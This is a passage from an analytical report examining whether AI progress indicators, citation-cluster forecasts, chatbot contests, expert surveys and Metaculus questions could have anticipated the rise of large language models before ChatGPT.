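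The share of media articles on AI that were positive stayed near 30% from mid-2016 until the 2018 edition, a period that includes the release of the Transformer, GPT and BERT. Mentions of AI in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments rose sharply from 2016, but the politicians may have been thinking of self-driving cars or job losses rather than language models.

One activity measure had a separate category for software that writes text. In February 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey asked 2,135 people which of nine AI capabilities their organisations had built into at least one part of the business. In North America, Europe and the developing markets, between 10% and 14% named natural-language generation, and only autonomous vehicles were named less often. These low figures mainly gave readers in 2018 a reason to focus on other AI capabilities. If repeated every year, the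 question might have shown adoption growing before ChatGPT.

The level of these counts depended on definitions. For most of its paper charts, the 2018 edition used a method from the publisher Elsevier, which searched for about 800 keywords and then used a trained classifier to remove false matches. The resulting count of AI papers was roughly twice that in the 2017 edition and about half that in a Chinese report that used another database. Trends measured with one method are more reliable than levels, but a fixed list of keywords is likely to miss work that researchers describe in new words.

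### The AI Vibrancy Index

Shoham and colleagues combined three of the indicators into one number, which they called the AI Vibrancy Index and described as a measure of the field's "liveliness". They divided each series by its value in 2010 and took the average:

V(t) = ⅓ × [P(t)/P(2010) + E(t)/E(2010) + I(t)/I(2010)]

P is the number of AI papers, E is enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses at several US universities, and I is venture-capital investment in AI start-ups. The index starts at 1 in 2010.

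The weights are equal, but according to the edition, investment largely drives the result because it grew the most. The table uses invented figures to show why, since the investment data are proprietary.

| Series | 2010 | 2017 | Contribution to the index's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Enrolment | 1 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Investment | 1 | 14 | 4.33 |
| Index | 1 | 7 | 6.00 |

Investment accounts for 72% of the growth. From then on, a 10% rise in investment moves the index seven times as far as a 10% rise in papers. If papers and enrolment both grow by 20% the next year while investment falls by 20%, the series become 2.4, 6 and 11.2, and the index drops from 7 to 6.5. A reader would conclude that AI had become less lively, although researchers published more papers, and more students enrolled.

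A geometric mean, the cube root of the three series multiplied together, would avoid this. The same percentage change in any series would then have the same effect on the index, which would rise by about 5% in the example. The compilers encouraged readers to change the weights to suit their views, though readers without access to the investment data, the most influential series, could do little with it.

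Better weights would not have made the index a warning of the transition, because the transition changed the kind of work researchers did, while the index measured total activity. Suppose every language researcher had switched in one year from building single-task systems to fine-tuning pretrained models. They might have published as many papers as before, taught as many students and attracted as much investment, in which case the index would not have moved. But it would have risen if investors had put more money into face recognition or warehouse robots.

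A rising index, like a rising count of papers, was still slight evidence for the shift to large language models. But GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, a small sum next to the billions in venture capital that the edition charted.

### Counting methods instead of papers

The 2018 edition broke down some of its paper counts by topic. The number of papers on neural networks grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. This acceleration reflects a change of method, the rise of deep learning, that a total for all AI papers would have obscured. But it came late, since AlexNet had already made deep learning popular in 2012.

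Keywords show a similar pattern. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* covers the two decades to 2017 and looks for bursts, periods in which a term suddenly becomes much more common. Eight terms, including "deep learning", "big data" and "expert systems", burst both in AI papers and in grants from the US National Science Foundation. None of the eight is about language. Anyone using such a list in 2018 to decide what to watch would have watched deep learning as a whole.

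Citations of particular papers could have given a more specific signal. The only such count in the 2018 AI Index is Sam Bowman's remark about BERT's first eight citations, which are too few to prove anything. A year later, the Index could have charted the share of new language papers that cited BERT. A share is better than a count because citations also rise when a field publishes more papers.

Citations of the Transformer paper would have been harder to interpret, because at first a citation might have meant only that a team was working on translation. The share of language papers that used a pretrained model would have been a clearer measure, but someone would have had to read or classify the papers to calculate it. That share would also have risen only as researchers adopted pretraining, so it would have confirmed the first stage of the transition rather than predicting it.

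Both measures could have misled readers about the second stage. BERT's users fine-tuned it, so a steep rise in its citations would have suggested that future models would also be fine-tuned. A count of papers reporting zero-shot results would have pointed to prompting, but in 2019 few people had a reason to choose that count over dozens of others.

### Forecasting growth from citation clusters

Computers can group papers by their citations, so nobody has to choose the topics in advance. IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017 to reduce technical surprise by forecasting two to five years ahead. FUSE's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later worked on a simpler method. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tested it on the whole of science in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*.

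They divided tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 "research communities", clusters of papers linked by citations. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year between its previous peak and three years after the forecast. Their score combined four signs: how recently the community had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun to cite newer work, and how many articles it had in 250 leading journals. The timing of the peak was informative by itself. Of the larger communities at their peak in 2013, 18% went on to exceptional growth, compared with under 1% of those that had peaked three years earlier.

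The researchers judged the forecasts as meteorologists judge storm warnings:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The critical success index (CSI) is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. If 100 communities are about to grow exceptionally and the method flags 150, 50 of them correctly, it has raised 100 false alarms and missed 50 communities, so its CSI is 50/200, or 25%. Klavans and colleagues used 25% as their standard because forecasters achieve roughly that score for major storms three days ahead. They met it in six of nine broad fields of science and in ten of eleven computing disciplines.

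This is much better evidence than a rising total. In the 2013 data, 1,177 of the 27,302 communities with at least 20 papers went on to exceptional growth. A method that just met the standard would flag half of those 1,177 and about 4.5% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. The invented ratio in the first section for a rise in AI papers was 1.2.

That ratio, however, applies to the growth of a community, and a community can grow without changing the rest of AI. The method was also weakest on new topics. When the researchers included communities with fewer than 20 papers, it missed the standard every year. Their model built from data up to 2012 could only assign later papers to existing communities, based on what those papers cited. It would probably have put the Transformer paper in a community on translation. OpenAI published its GPT and GPT-2 papers on its own website,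 and a database of journals and conferences can easily miss such work.

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied the same 8% threshold to AI. It found 600 active AI clusters in data up to May 2020, the month the GPT-3 paper appeared, and forecast extreme growth for 161 of them. If one in three of those forecasts were correct, about 54 clusters would have grown that fast. An official with the list would still have needed an expert to pick out the few clusters that could change how people use computers.

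### "Measuring AI Development"

Jack Clark of the AI Index's steering committee tried combining citation clusters with test scores. Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021), in *Measuring AI Development*, set out a procedure that a government could repeat as new papers came in:

1. Choose 10 to 20 important papers on a topic.
2. Find the citation cluster that contains most of them, and count its papers, countries, organisations and authors.
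3. Read papers from the cluster to find a common benchmark, and check whether scores are improving.

The last step guards against mistaking popularity for progress. The researchers tried the procedure on re-identification (recognising the same person or vehicle on different cameras), speaker recognition and image synthesis.

The method worked well for the first two topics, re-identification and speaker recognition. One cluster contained 12 of the 14 chosen papers on re-identification, and another contained all 15 on speaker recognition. From 2010 to 2020, publications grew by 40% a year in the first cluster and 33% in the second. Accuracy on a hard re-identification test had also roughly doubled since 2018. Chinese institutions accounted for 58% of the affiliations on re-identification papers, compared with 27% for AI as a whole, a detail that a policymaker might act on.

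The paper's text gives 27% annual growth for all AI publications, but its chart shows a rise from about 141,000 papers in 2010 to 271,000 in 2020, or about 7% a year. If the chart is right, the two specialised topics outgrew the field by far more than the text suggests.

The procedure failed for image synthesis. The best cluster lacked five of the twelve chosen papers, and it included unrelated work because researchers used the main technique, generative adversarial networks, for many other purposes. Clark and colleagues left the topic out of their count and recommended searching several clusters in such cases.

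That failure matters most for the shift to large language models, because they apply to many tasks and work on them was likely to be scattered in the same way. A procedure that finds narrow, self-contained topics more easily than general-purpose techniques is poorly suited to detecting such a shift.

The scatter could have served as an indicator in its own right. If sᵢ is the share of a paper's citations that come from cluster i, then

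N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

is the effective number of clusters that use it. A paper with 300 citations from one cluster has N = 1. If it has 30 from each of ten clusters, N = 10, though the total is the same. A rising N for the Transformer or BERT would have shown a technique spreading from one task to many. It would not have been conclusive, since a popular training algorithm or piece of software also collects citations from everywhere.

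*Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century*, a CSET paper by Clark and colleagues, was not an attempt to forecast, according to its online introduction. It appeared in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3, and none of its three case studies was about generating text. The researchers also pointed out that publication data leave out private research, a growing problem once companies began to treat their best models as products.

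CSET added the development of large language models to its tracked topics only in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, used Google's Gemini model to summarise each paper in a sentence and then classify it as relevant or not. They found 58,764 relevant papers published since 2010. In a test sample, the method caught every relevant paper, and 88% of the papers it selected were relevant. They noted that keyword searches take a lot of work to maintain and risk "going stale". Their method can be applied to old papers, but someone must first describe the topic to the model, and in 2018 hardly anyone would have thought to describe large language model development.

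## Human-level milestones and the gaps the reports admitted

Every AI Index from 2017 to 2019 listed cases of machines beating people, which are easier to remember than a count of papers. The editors also admitted to gaps in their coverage, including conversation, the ability that later made ChatGPT popular.

### The milestone lists

The 2017 list had 11 entries. Shoham and colleagues added four in 2018, and the 2019 AI Index brought the total to 18.

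| Type of achievement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Images and medicine | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Speech recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Protein structure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 18 |

The games range from Othello and chess to poker and the video game StarCraft II. One is the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, partly a language task, which IBM's Watson won in 2011. Only the translation entry, on a Microsoft system for Chinese news, is close to the work that led to GPT-3, and that entry does not mention the Transformer.

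The 2019 list also left out language milestones reported in the same chapter. Eleven pages before the list, the editors reported that systems had passed the human score on GLUE that June. Anyone who turned straight to the list would have thought machines were overtaking people mainly at games.

Five of the 18 entries cover the years from 1980 to 2015, and the other 13 cover 2016 to 2019. This is weak evidence that progress accelerated, because the editors started the list in 2017, when recent events were fresh in their minds, and gave no rule for what to include. Some entries don't fit the heading. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that plays the video game Dota 2, was listed in 2018 for beating amateurs, although it had lost to professionals. The 2019 edition repeated this description in December, eight months after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions. The entry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's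 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, includes no comparison with humans.

Both editions carried a warning that the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". Speech recognition shows how narrow a good result could be. Microsoft and IBM made the list for coming close to human accuracy on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls. In the EFF tracker, Eckersley and Nasser report that another speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, got 3.3% of the words wrong in recordings without background noise and 21.8% in recordings with it.

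The warning was sound, but it also meant that the list could hardly help anyone foresee the transition, which was a gain in generality.

### False alarms from games and medicine

A reader who ignored the warning would probably have expected the first general-purpose systems to come from game-playing. The 2019 edition's chart of training compute, which had DeepMind's Go program at the top, would have strengthened that expectation.

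Games suit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a higher score. OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of Dota 2 against itself every day, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Summarising a letter offers neither unlimited practice nor a final score, so skill at Dota 2 was a poor guide to when a machine would be able to summarise one. GPT-3 acquired skills like summarising by predicting text instead.

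The game results did, however, provide some evidence for a method that mattered in the third stage, though a reader in 2018 had no reason to connect them with a chatbot. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 players with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, and later used PPO to help turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT, replacing the game's score with one based on people's judgements of the replies.

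The medical entries could have misled people in a different way, by leading them to expect that AI's first effect on ordinary people would be to replace medical specialists. One system classified skin cancer about as well as 21 dermatologists, after training on 129,450 images. Another graded prostate cancer with 70% accuracy, against an average of 61% for general pathologists. A third detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, more accurately than specialists, with fewer missed cases but slightly more false positives.

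Some of this technology reached patients. In April 2018 the US regulator, the FDA, authorised a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image. But each of these systems interpreted one kind of image, which is a small part of what a specialist does.

Watson is a clearer case of a false alarm. After it won *Jeopardy!*, IBM promoted it to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it. This was public by early 2017, months before the first AI Index listed the win. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

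AlphaFold, by contrast, deserved the attention. Its successor predicted protein structures so well that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold was still a system for one task, so taking it seriously would have helped a reader anticipate progress in biology but not in language models.

### The "What's Missing?" pages

The editors acknowledged in the 2017 edition that their data left out important abilities, including dialogue and common sense. Commenting on that edition, Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia pointed out a bias towards data that were easy to get. This bias may be why the milestone list contains so many games, since every match has a date and a winner.

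Grosz had joined the steering committee by the 2018 edition, but the gap remained. Francesca Rossi of IBM wrote on the "What's Missing?" pages that question-answering systems were useful but could not sustain a dialogue, and that common sense was still a challenge. She thought the index could track results from Winograd schemas (pronoun puzzles), school science exams and IBM's debating program.

Shoham and colleagues already covered Winograd schemas through GLUE and science exams through ARC. The debating program was the only one of Rossi's suggestions that involved dialogue, and it was one company's project rather than a test other teams could take. Following her advice would therefore have added little information about conversation.

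Rossi and two other contributors also asked for data on causality research, cooperation between people and machines, household robots, government spending and military AI. A policymaker reading those pages would have found about half a dozen gaps and no reason to prioritize conversation over the others.

### Mitsuku's 90%

EFF's tracker did include a measure of conversation, based on results from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike chatbot. In its qualifying round, the organisers asked every program the same questions and rated each reply as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. A chatbot called Mitsuku scored 90% in 2016.

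Steve Worswick built Mitsuku from a large collection of hand-written rules in AIML, a chatbot programming language. Each rule has a pattern and a reply. For example, the pattern "WHO SAID *", where the asterisk stands for any words, might have the reply "You just said that!" The program finds the pattern that best matches the user's sentence and prints its reply. A rule can also copy words from the question, store the user's name or run a small routine, such as counting letters. Mitsuku was good at answering questions that Worswick had foreseen but had few rules for handling others.

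*AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018), the organiser's record of the qualifying round, gives the replies of 11 programs to 20 questions, with up to two marks for each. When the judge asked who said "I have a dream", Mitsuku replied, "You just said that!" When the judge asked for the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees, it replied that Earth is the third planet, presumably because the words "what is the third" matched a rule about astronomy. None of the programs gave the correct angle, 60 degrees. When asked how many letters are in "abracadabra", eight gave the correct number, 11, probably because their developers had prepared for that kind of question.

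The marking also rewarded evasion. A program called Tutor came first with 27 marks out of 40, and 8 of those came from four such replies. It said that it had no idea where to look for love, that it wasn't sure who said "I have a dream", that asking someone's age was impolite, and that it had no film to recommend. Each reply got the full two marks. Another program, Aidan, correctly named Martin Luther King as the speaker and got the same two marks.

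The organisers wanted to know how humanlike the programs were, and a person might not know the answer either. But it makes the score hard to interpret. Ignoring half marks, it is roughly

S = k + (1 − k)e

where k is the share of questions that a program really answers and e is the share of its other replies that pass as plausible. A program that answers half the questions and evades the rest successfully 80% of the time scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%.

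People can easily mistake a program for a person. *The Loebner Prize 1990-2019*, a set of university course notes, includes a story about a vice-president who exchanged messages with a program, thinking a colleague was typing. When he forgot a full stop, the program stopped answering, and he phoned the colleague to ask why he was being "so snotty".

The 2018 questions also didn't test whether a program could keep a conversation going, because each could be answered without remembering the others. A program whose replies are plausible 90% of the time has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of giving 20 plausible replies in a row, assuming its failures are independent.

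Two of the questions were Winograd schemas, which Rossi wanted the AI Index to track. In one, someone had to go to the toilet during a film because "it was too long", and the judge asked what was too long. The winning program, Tutor, did not answer either question, while a program called Momo solved both and finished eighth.

The contest could also have misled people about methods. Mary, which finished seventh, seems to have searched a collection of answers people had posted online. When the judge asked whether it consented to having "this conversation" recorded, it replied with information about Converse shoes, and when asked for a film recommendation, it suggested a toothbrush. Anyone who compared Mary with Mitsuku in 2018 would have thought that careful hand-written rules were a better route to conversation than large amounts of web text.

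### The trend in Loebner scores

Eckersley and Nasser warned that the metric was "not stable", because the questions had to change every year. The table combines their figures with the marks Martin reports for 2018, expressed as percentages of 40.

| Program | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 62.5 |
| Tutor | 80.8 | – | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Rose | 89.2 | 75.0 | 77.5 | – |
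| Arckon | – | – | 77.5 | 50.0 |

Mitsuku's score fell by almost 28 points between 2016 and 2018, yet it won the final in both years, so the questions had probably become harder or the marking stricter. A chart of these scores would have made machine conversation seem to get much worse in the year of GPT and BERT. Eckersley and Nasser suggested putting each year's questions to the best programs from earlier years. If a program's author had not changed it, the difference between its old and new scores would show how much harder the test had become.

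Results from the finals were no better as a measure of progress. According to VentureBeat's *Mitsuku chatbot wins most humanlike A.I. Loebner Prize again*, Mitsuku scored 1.25 in the 2016 final, where the best possible score was 1. This appears to be an average of the judges' rankings, which would stay the same if every program became twice as good. VentureBeat also says Apple's Siri came 14th as an unofficial entry in 2013, so success in the contest evidently had little to do with mass use.

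Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reported that Mitsuku had won for the fourth year running in September 2019. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 seven months earlier. The 90% score exaggerated what chatbots could do in 2016, and Mitsuku's run of wins made it look as if nothing had changed by 2019.

EFF's staff saw that the high score was misleading and marked the contest "not solved". They marked the Hutter Prize, the text-prediction test, as solved. But they listed conversation and text prediction as separate problems, so readers had no hint that progress in predicting text might produce a program that could hold a conversation.

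### Tasks with no progress

The 2019 AI Index included among its open questions how to measure tasks on which nobody is making progress. It noted that many measures exist because developers can already build systems that partly solve the task.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a test has 20 questions and a system has a 0.1% chance of getting each one right. It will score zero 98% of the time. A system that is ten times better, with a 1% chance on each question, will still score zero 82% of the time. When it does, its developers have no progress to publish and the editors have none to plot. With 1,000 questions, the two systems would average one and ten correct answers, which would make the improvement visible. But somebody would have to write and mark them all, which is expensive for a task like conversation.

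The same edition did report little progress on one set of tasks, the Omniglot challenge, which uses handwritten characters from many alphabets. A program has to recognise a new character after seeing one example, work out how its parts fit together, draw further examples, and invent characters of its own. Over three years, neural networks had improved at recognition but still did worse than a method designed for the challenge, and they had improved less on the other tasks. Brenden Lake of New York University, who created Omniglot, told the editors that machines would need to learn from less data and adapt what they had learned to new tasks.

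Five months later, GPT-3 could do much of this with text. Omniglot drew attention to the right kind of ability, but the slow progress with handwriting would have made a reader think that the ability was far off in every domain.

EFF's tracker had two similar gaps. Eckersley and Nasser listed learning from a single example as a problem but gave no measure for it. They also listed "building systems that solve a wide range of diverse problems", which is close to a definition of the shift to large language models. They proposed measuring this by whether one system could solve every other solved problem in the tracker. Those problems included Go, speech recognition and labelling photographs, so GPT-3 and a spam filter would both have failed. Counting the problems one system could handle would at least have distinguished between them.

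### Knowing where to look, but not when

The compilers deserve some credit for naming dialogue, common sense, generality and learning from few examples before GPT-3, since all four turned out to matter. On a generous reading, they knew which abilities to track and lacked only a good test.

But experts had been naming the same gaps for decades. Eckersley and Nasser called conversation "the classic AI progress measure". Rossi could have written almost the same comment in 1998 or 2008, when no such change was near. Experts would have listed dialogue as unsolved whether or not the transition was coming, so the listing was very little evidence that it was (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The reports also didn't say when the gaps would close, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to prepare for 2020 or 2050.

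The less generous reading is the more convincing answer to whether the reports gave a warning. The lists of gaps could still have helped the editors decide what to measure. In response to Rossi in 2018, they could have written a fixed set of dialogues and marked the replies for both correctness and plausibility. They could then have used it to test Mitsuku and the smaller versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. The 2019 edition would have had a baseline from before GPT-3, and the 2021 edition could have reported the change in time to warn of ChatGPT.

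## Expert surveys and forecasts

The dashboards' editors knew that their charts did not cover conversation or common sense, but they did not estimate when machines would acquire either. Between 2016 and 2023, survey teams asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to write a school essay or a simple program, and in 2019 the AI Index asked the public its own forecasting question.

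### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the first of these surveys in May and June 2016, a year before the Transformer was introduced. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The survey covered 32 tasks, but each respondent saw only a few, so each task received between 24 and 52 forecasts.

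The task descriptions were fairly exact. For translation, a machine had to do about as well as a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. For essay writing, it had to produce an essay that would earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. For programming, it had to write short, readable Python code for simple jobs such as sorting a list, given a specification and some examples. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to.

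Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both groups to get their published dates. Two later reviews, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* and Patrick Levermore (2023), used only the median replies of the people who had given years. The table shows both sets of dates for the main language tasks, along with the results of a repeat survey in 2022 and Alexander's judgement of when AI first did each task.

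| Task | 2016, published date | 2016, median year given | 2022, median | First done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Look up simple facts better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
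| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | not by 2023 |

Alexander was at first amazed by the 2016 forecasts. Of the 32 tasks, he found that six came sooner than expected and six came later, and he singled out the essay, which the experts had dated exactly right. But only their median year was right, and the published date was three years too late. Levermore, grading in February 2023, did not think AI could write the essay yet.

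In the 2023 blog post *Language models surprised us*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined the 2016 forecasts' errors by subject. Cotra found the forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, but the errors had a clear pattern. Games and robotics advanced more slowly than the experts expected, while language and programming advanced faster. The published dates in the table fit this pattern. AI did five of the eight tasks by 2023, all ahead of the forecast dates, by an average of three years. The experts had also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2019 and to fold laundry by about 2022, but it had done neither by 2023.

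Being right on average was therefore not much help to someone who wanted to know which part of AI would change. Levermore's figures make it possible to check this. He gave the experts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability that the experts gave to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore considered this fairly good, since they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by early 2023 and he counted 10. However, someone who gave every task the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22. The experts seem to have had a good sense of the overall pace but only a slight sense of which tasks would come first. Levermore's method may understate their skill,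 because he rounded most of their probabilities down.

Still, the survey gave schools better notice than any chart in the AI Index did. Anyone who read in the July 2018 journal version that machines would probably be able to write essays by 2026 had more than four years to prepare for ChatGPT. A cautious head teacher would also have wanted the early end of the range. The median respondent who gave years put a 10% chance on machines writing the essay by 2018.

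The survey by Grace and colleagues gave no sign of the shift from many systems to one. Respondents dated translation, essays, programming and telephone banking separately, as if each would need its own invention. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and the answer was 2061. For language, they asked about nothing in between, such as when a single program would do all four jobs. If researchers had expected one system to do them all, their dates would presumably have been closer together than 2023 and 2049.

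### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

A second survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), collected most of its answers in September and October 2019, after GPT-2 and before GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues analysed forecasts from 296 researchers. For 13 of the 18 tasks repeated from 2016, the expected date had moved closer, even though someone now had to achieve the task and publish the result, whereas before it only had to be feasible. The date for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect the new Transformer-based language models, citing BERT.

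A dashboard could have reported a 25-year jump in a forecast about writing, but the jump has some weaknesses as a signal. Only 27 people had answered the question in 2016, and their answers give 2046, 2049 or 2059 depending on how one combines them. The date for winning a student mathematics contest moved even further, by 29 years, so the respondents may simply have become more hopeful about AI in general. The decisive problem was that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2022, two years after GPT-3. Had their results appeared in January 2020, they would have given readers four months' notice.

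Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the original survey that same summer. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 researchers, 17% of those contacted, replied between 12 June and 3 August. GPT-3 had been public for two years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed.

These forecasts were much worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, and the experts had predicted all nine too late. Eight fell outside the range that the experts were 90% sure of. Some had already been done before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that questions about tasks already done meant something harder. Alexander checked this against five of the tasks, which nobody had done when the survey took place. His judges ruled that ChatGPT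 was the first system to do them, and the experts had put them four to ten years away. The right answer was zero years, because the survey counted a task as possible if a top laboratory could do it within a year.

Cotra drew the same conclusion from the tasks of writing a school essay and answering open-ended factual questions. The experts had expected AI to take years to do these, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did them within months.

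Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, and would choose much the same number whenever they were asked. Someone who takes "hard but not impossible" to mean six years would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. He compared the two surveys and found that the typical date had moved three years later in the six years between them, half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 survey's success was partly luck, because respondents gave their usual five to ten years for medium-hard tasks and AI happened to manage several of them on time.

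Forecasts changed greatly with the wording of the question, which supports the view that respondents had not worked them out beforehand. In 2016, researchers predicted that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every *occupation* only by 2138. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, respondents asked for years put the task milestone 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

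The result journalists quote most from these surveys is the predicted date when machines will outperform people at everything, but that date is a poor early-warning signal.

| Survey | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| September–October 2019, easier definition | 296 | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The estimated date moved by one year over the six years in which the Transformer, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, then by 13 years in the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Dates for individual tasks moved by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The headline date is a lagging indicator because most researchers changed their minds at about the same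 time as the public.

### The AI Index's question about SuperGLUE

In August 2019, the AI Index partnered with Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. They asked whether a single language model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, by May 2020. When the AI Index report went to press that December, the question had 127 predictions, with a median probability of 90%.

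Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) shows a final forecast of 85% and a resolution of "no" on 3 May 2020. The forecast was reasonable, because T5 had already scored 88.9 and about five months remained to gain the 1.1 points needed to reach 90. On the site's scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast that is certain and right scores 100. The crowd scored −125.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 79% would have.

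Later forecasts about the same leaderboard were better. In August 2020, Barnett (2020) asked *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, which was an average score of 89.8. The crowd's median forecast was March 2021, and a model reached that score on 30 December 2020. In another Metaculus (2020) question that winter, the crowd forecast that the best score as of 14 June 2021 would be 90.5, and it was 90.4.

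By the usual standards, the forecasters went from badly wrong to almost perfect, but neither result had much to do with the shift to large language models. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, 25 days after the first question closed with a "no". Even if GPT-3 had come out a month earlier, its few-shot average of 71.8 would not have changed the answer. Anyone who had confidently forecast "no" would have earned an excellent score but been no better prepared for GPT-3. The people who said 90% perhaps understood the general trend better, since they believed that language models were improving fast.

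Readers can roughly estimate in advance how useful a forecasting question will be. Suppose a reader in 2019 gives prompting a 20% chance of becoming useful soon. A question helps the reader update that estimate only if different answers would lead to different probabilities. Either answer to the SuperGLUE question would have left the reader at about 20%, because fine-tuned systems could score 90% whether or not prompting ever worked.

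Now suppose the AI Index had asked whether any model would score 60 on SuperGLUE by June 2020 with at most 32 examples per task and no fine-tuning. If "yes" would raise the reader's 20% to 70% and "no" would lower it to 10%, then a consistent reader must give "yes" a chance of one in six:

(1/6 × 70%) + (5/6 × 10%) = 20%

A forecast well above one in six would have been a warning, and so would the answer to the question. Someone could have had the idea in August 2019, because GPT-2's results without task-specific training had been public for six months. The crowd might well have forecast 5%. The AI Index would then have published a falsely reassuring forecast in December, but readers would at least have learned in May that something forecasters thought very unlikely had happened.

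A question of this kind appeared on Metaculus in September 2020. It was a much better question, but it came four months after the event it could have helped people foresee. *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020) concerns the same test but allows only a few examples. The median forecast was 107 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 had, so many forecasters evidently thought that better training could close the remaining 18 points without a larger model.

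### Believers and sceptics in 2019 and 2020

A few people immediately drew strong conclusions from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Scott Alexander, who later reviewed the expert surveys, published a blog post in February 2019 titled *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. His evidence was that the model could summarise and translate a little although nobody had trained it to. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. Branwen argued that GPT-3 was mainly a bigger GPT-2 with nearly the same design, that its ability to learn from examples in the prompt had grown with its size, and that the curves showed no sign of levelling off. Since GPT-3 had also cost very little compared with what a large company or a government could spend, Branwen expected much larger and much more capable models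 to follow.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, the New York University cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple stories to complete. In one, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2's completion gave the total as seventeen. Marcus concluded that predicting text does not produce a reliable understanding of the world and that researchers should invest in other approaches. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of similar failures by GPT-3.

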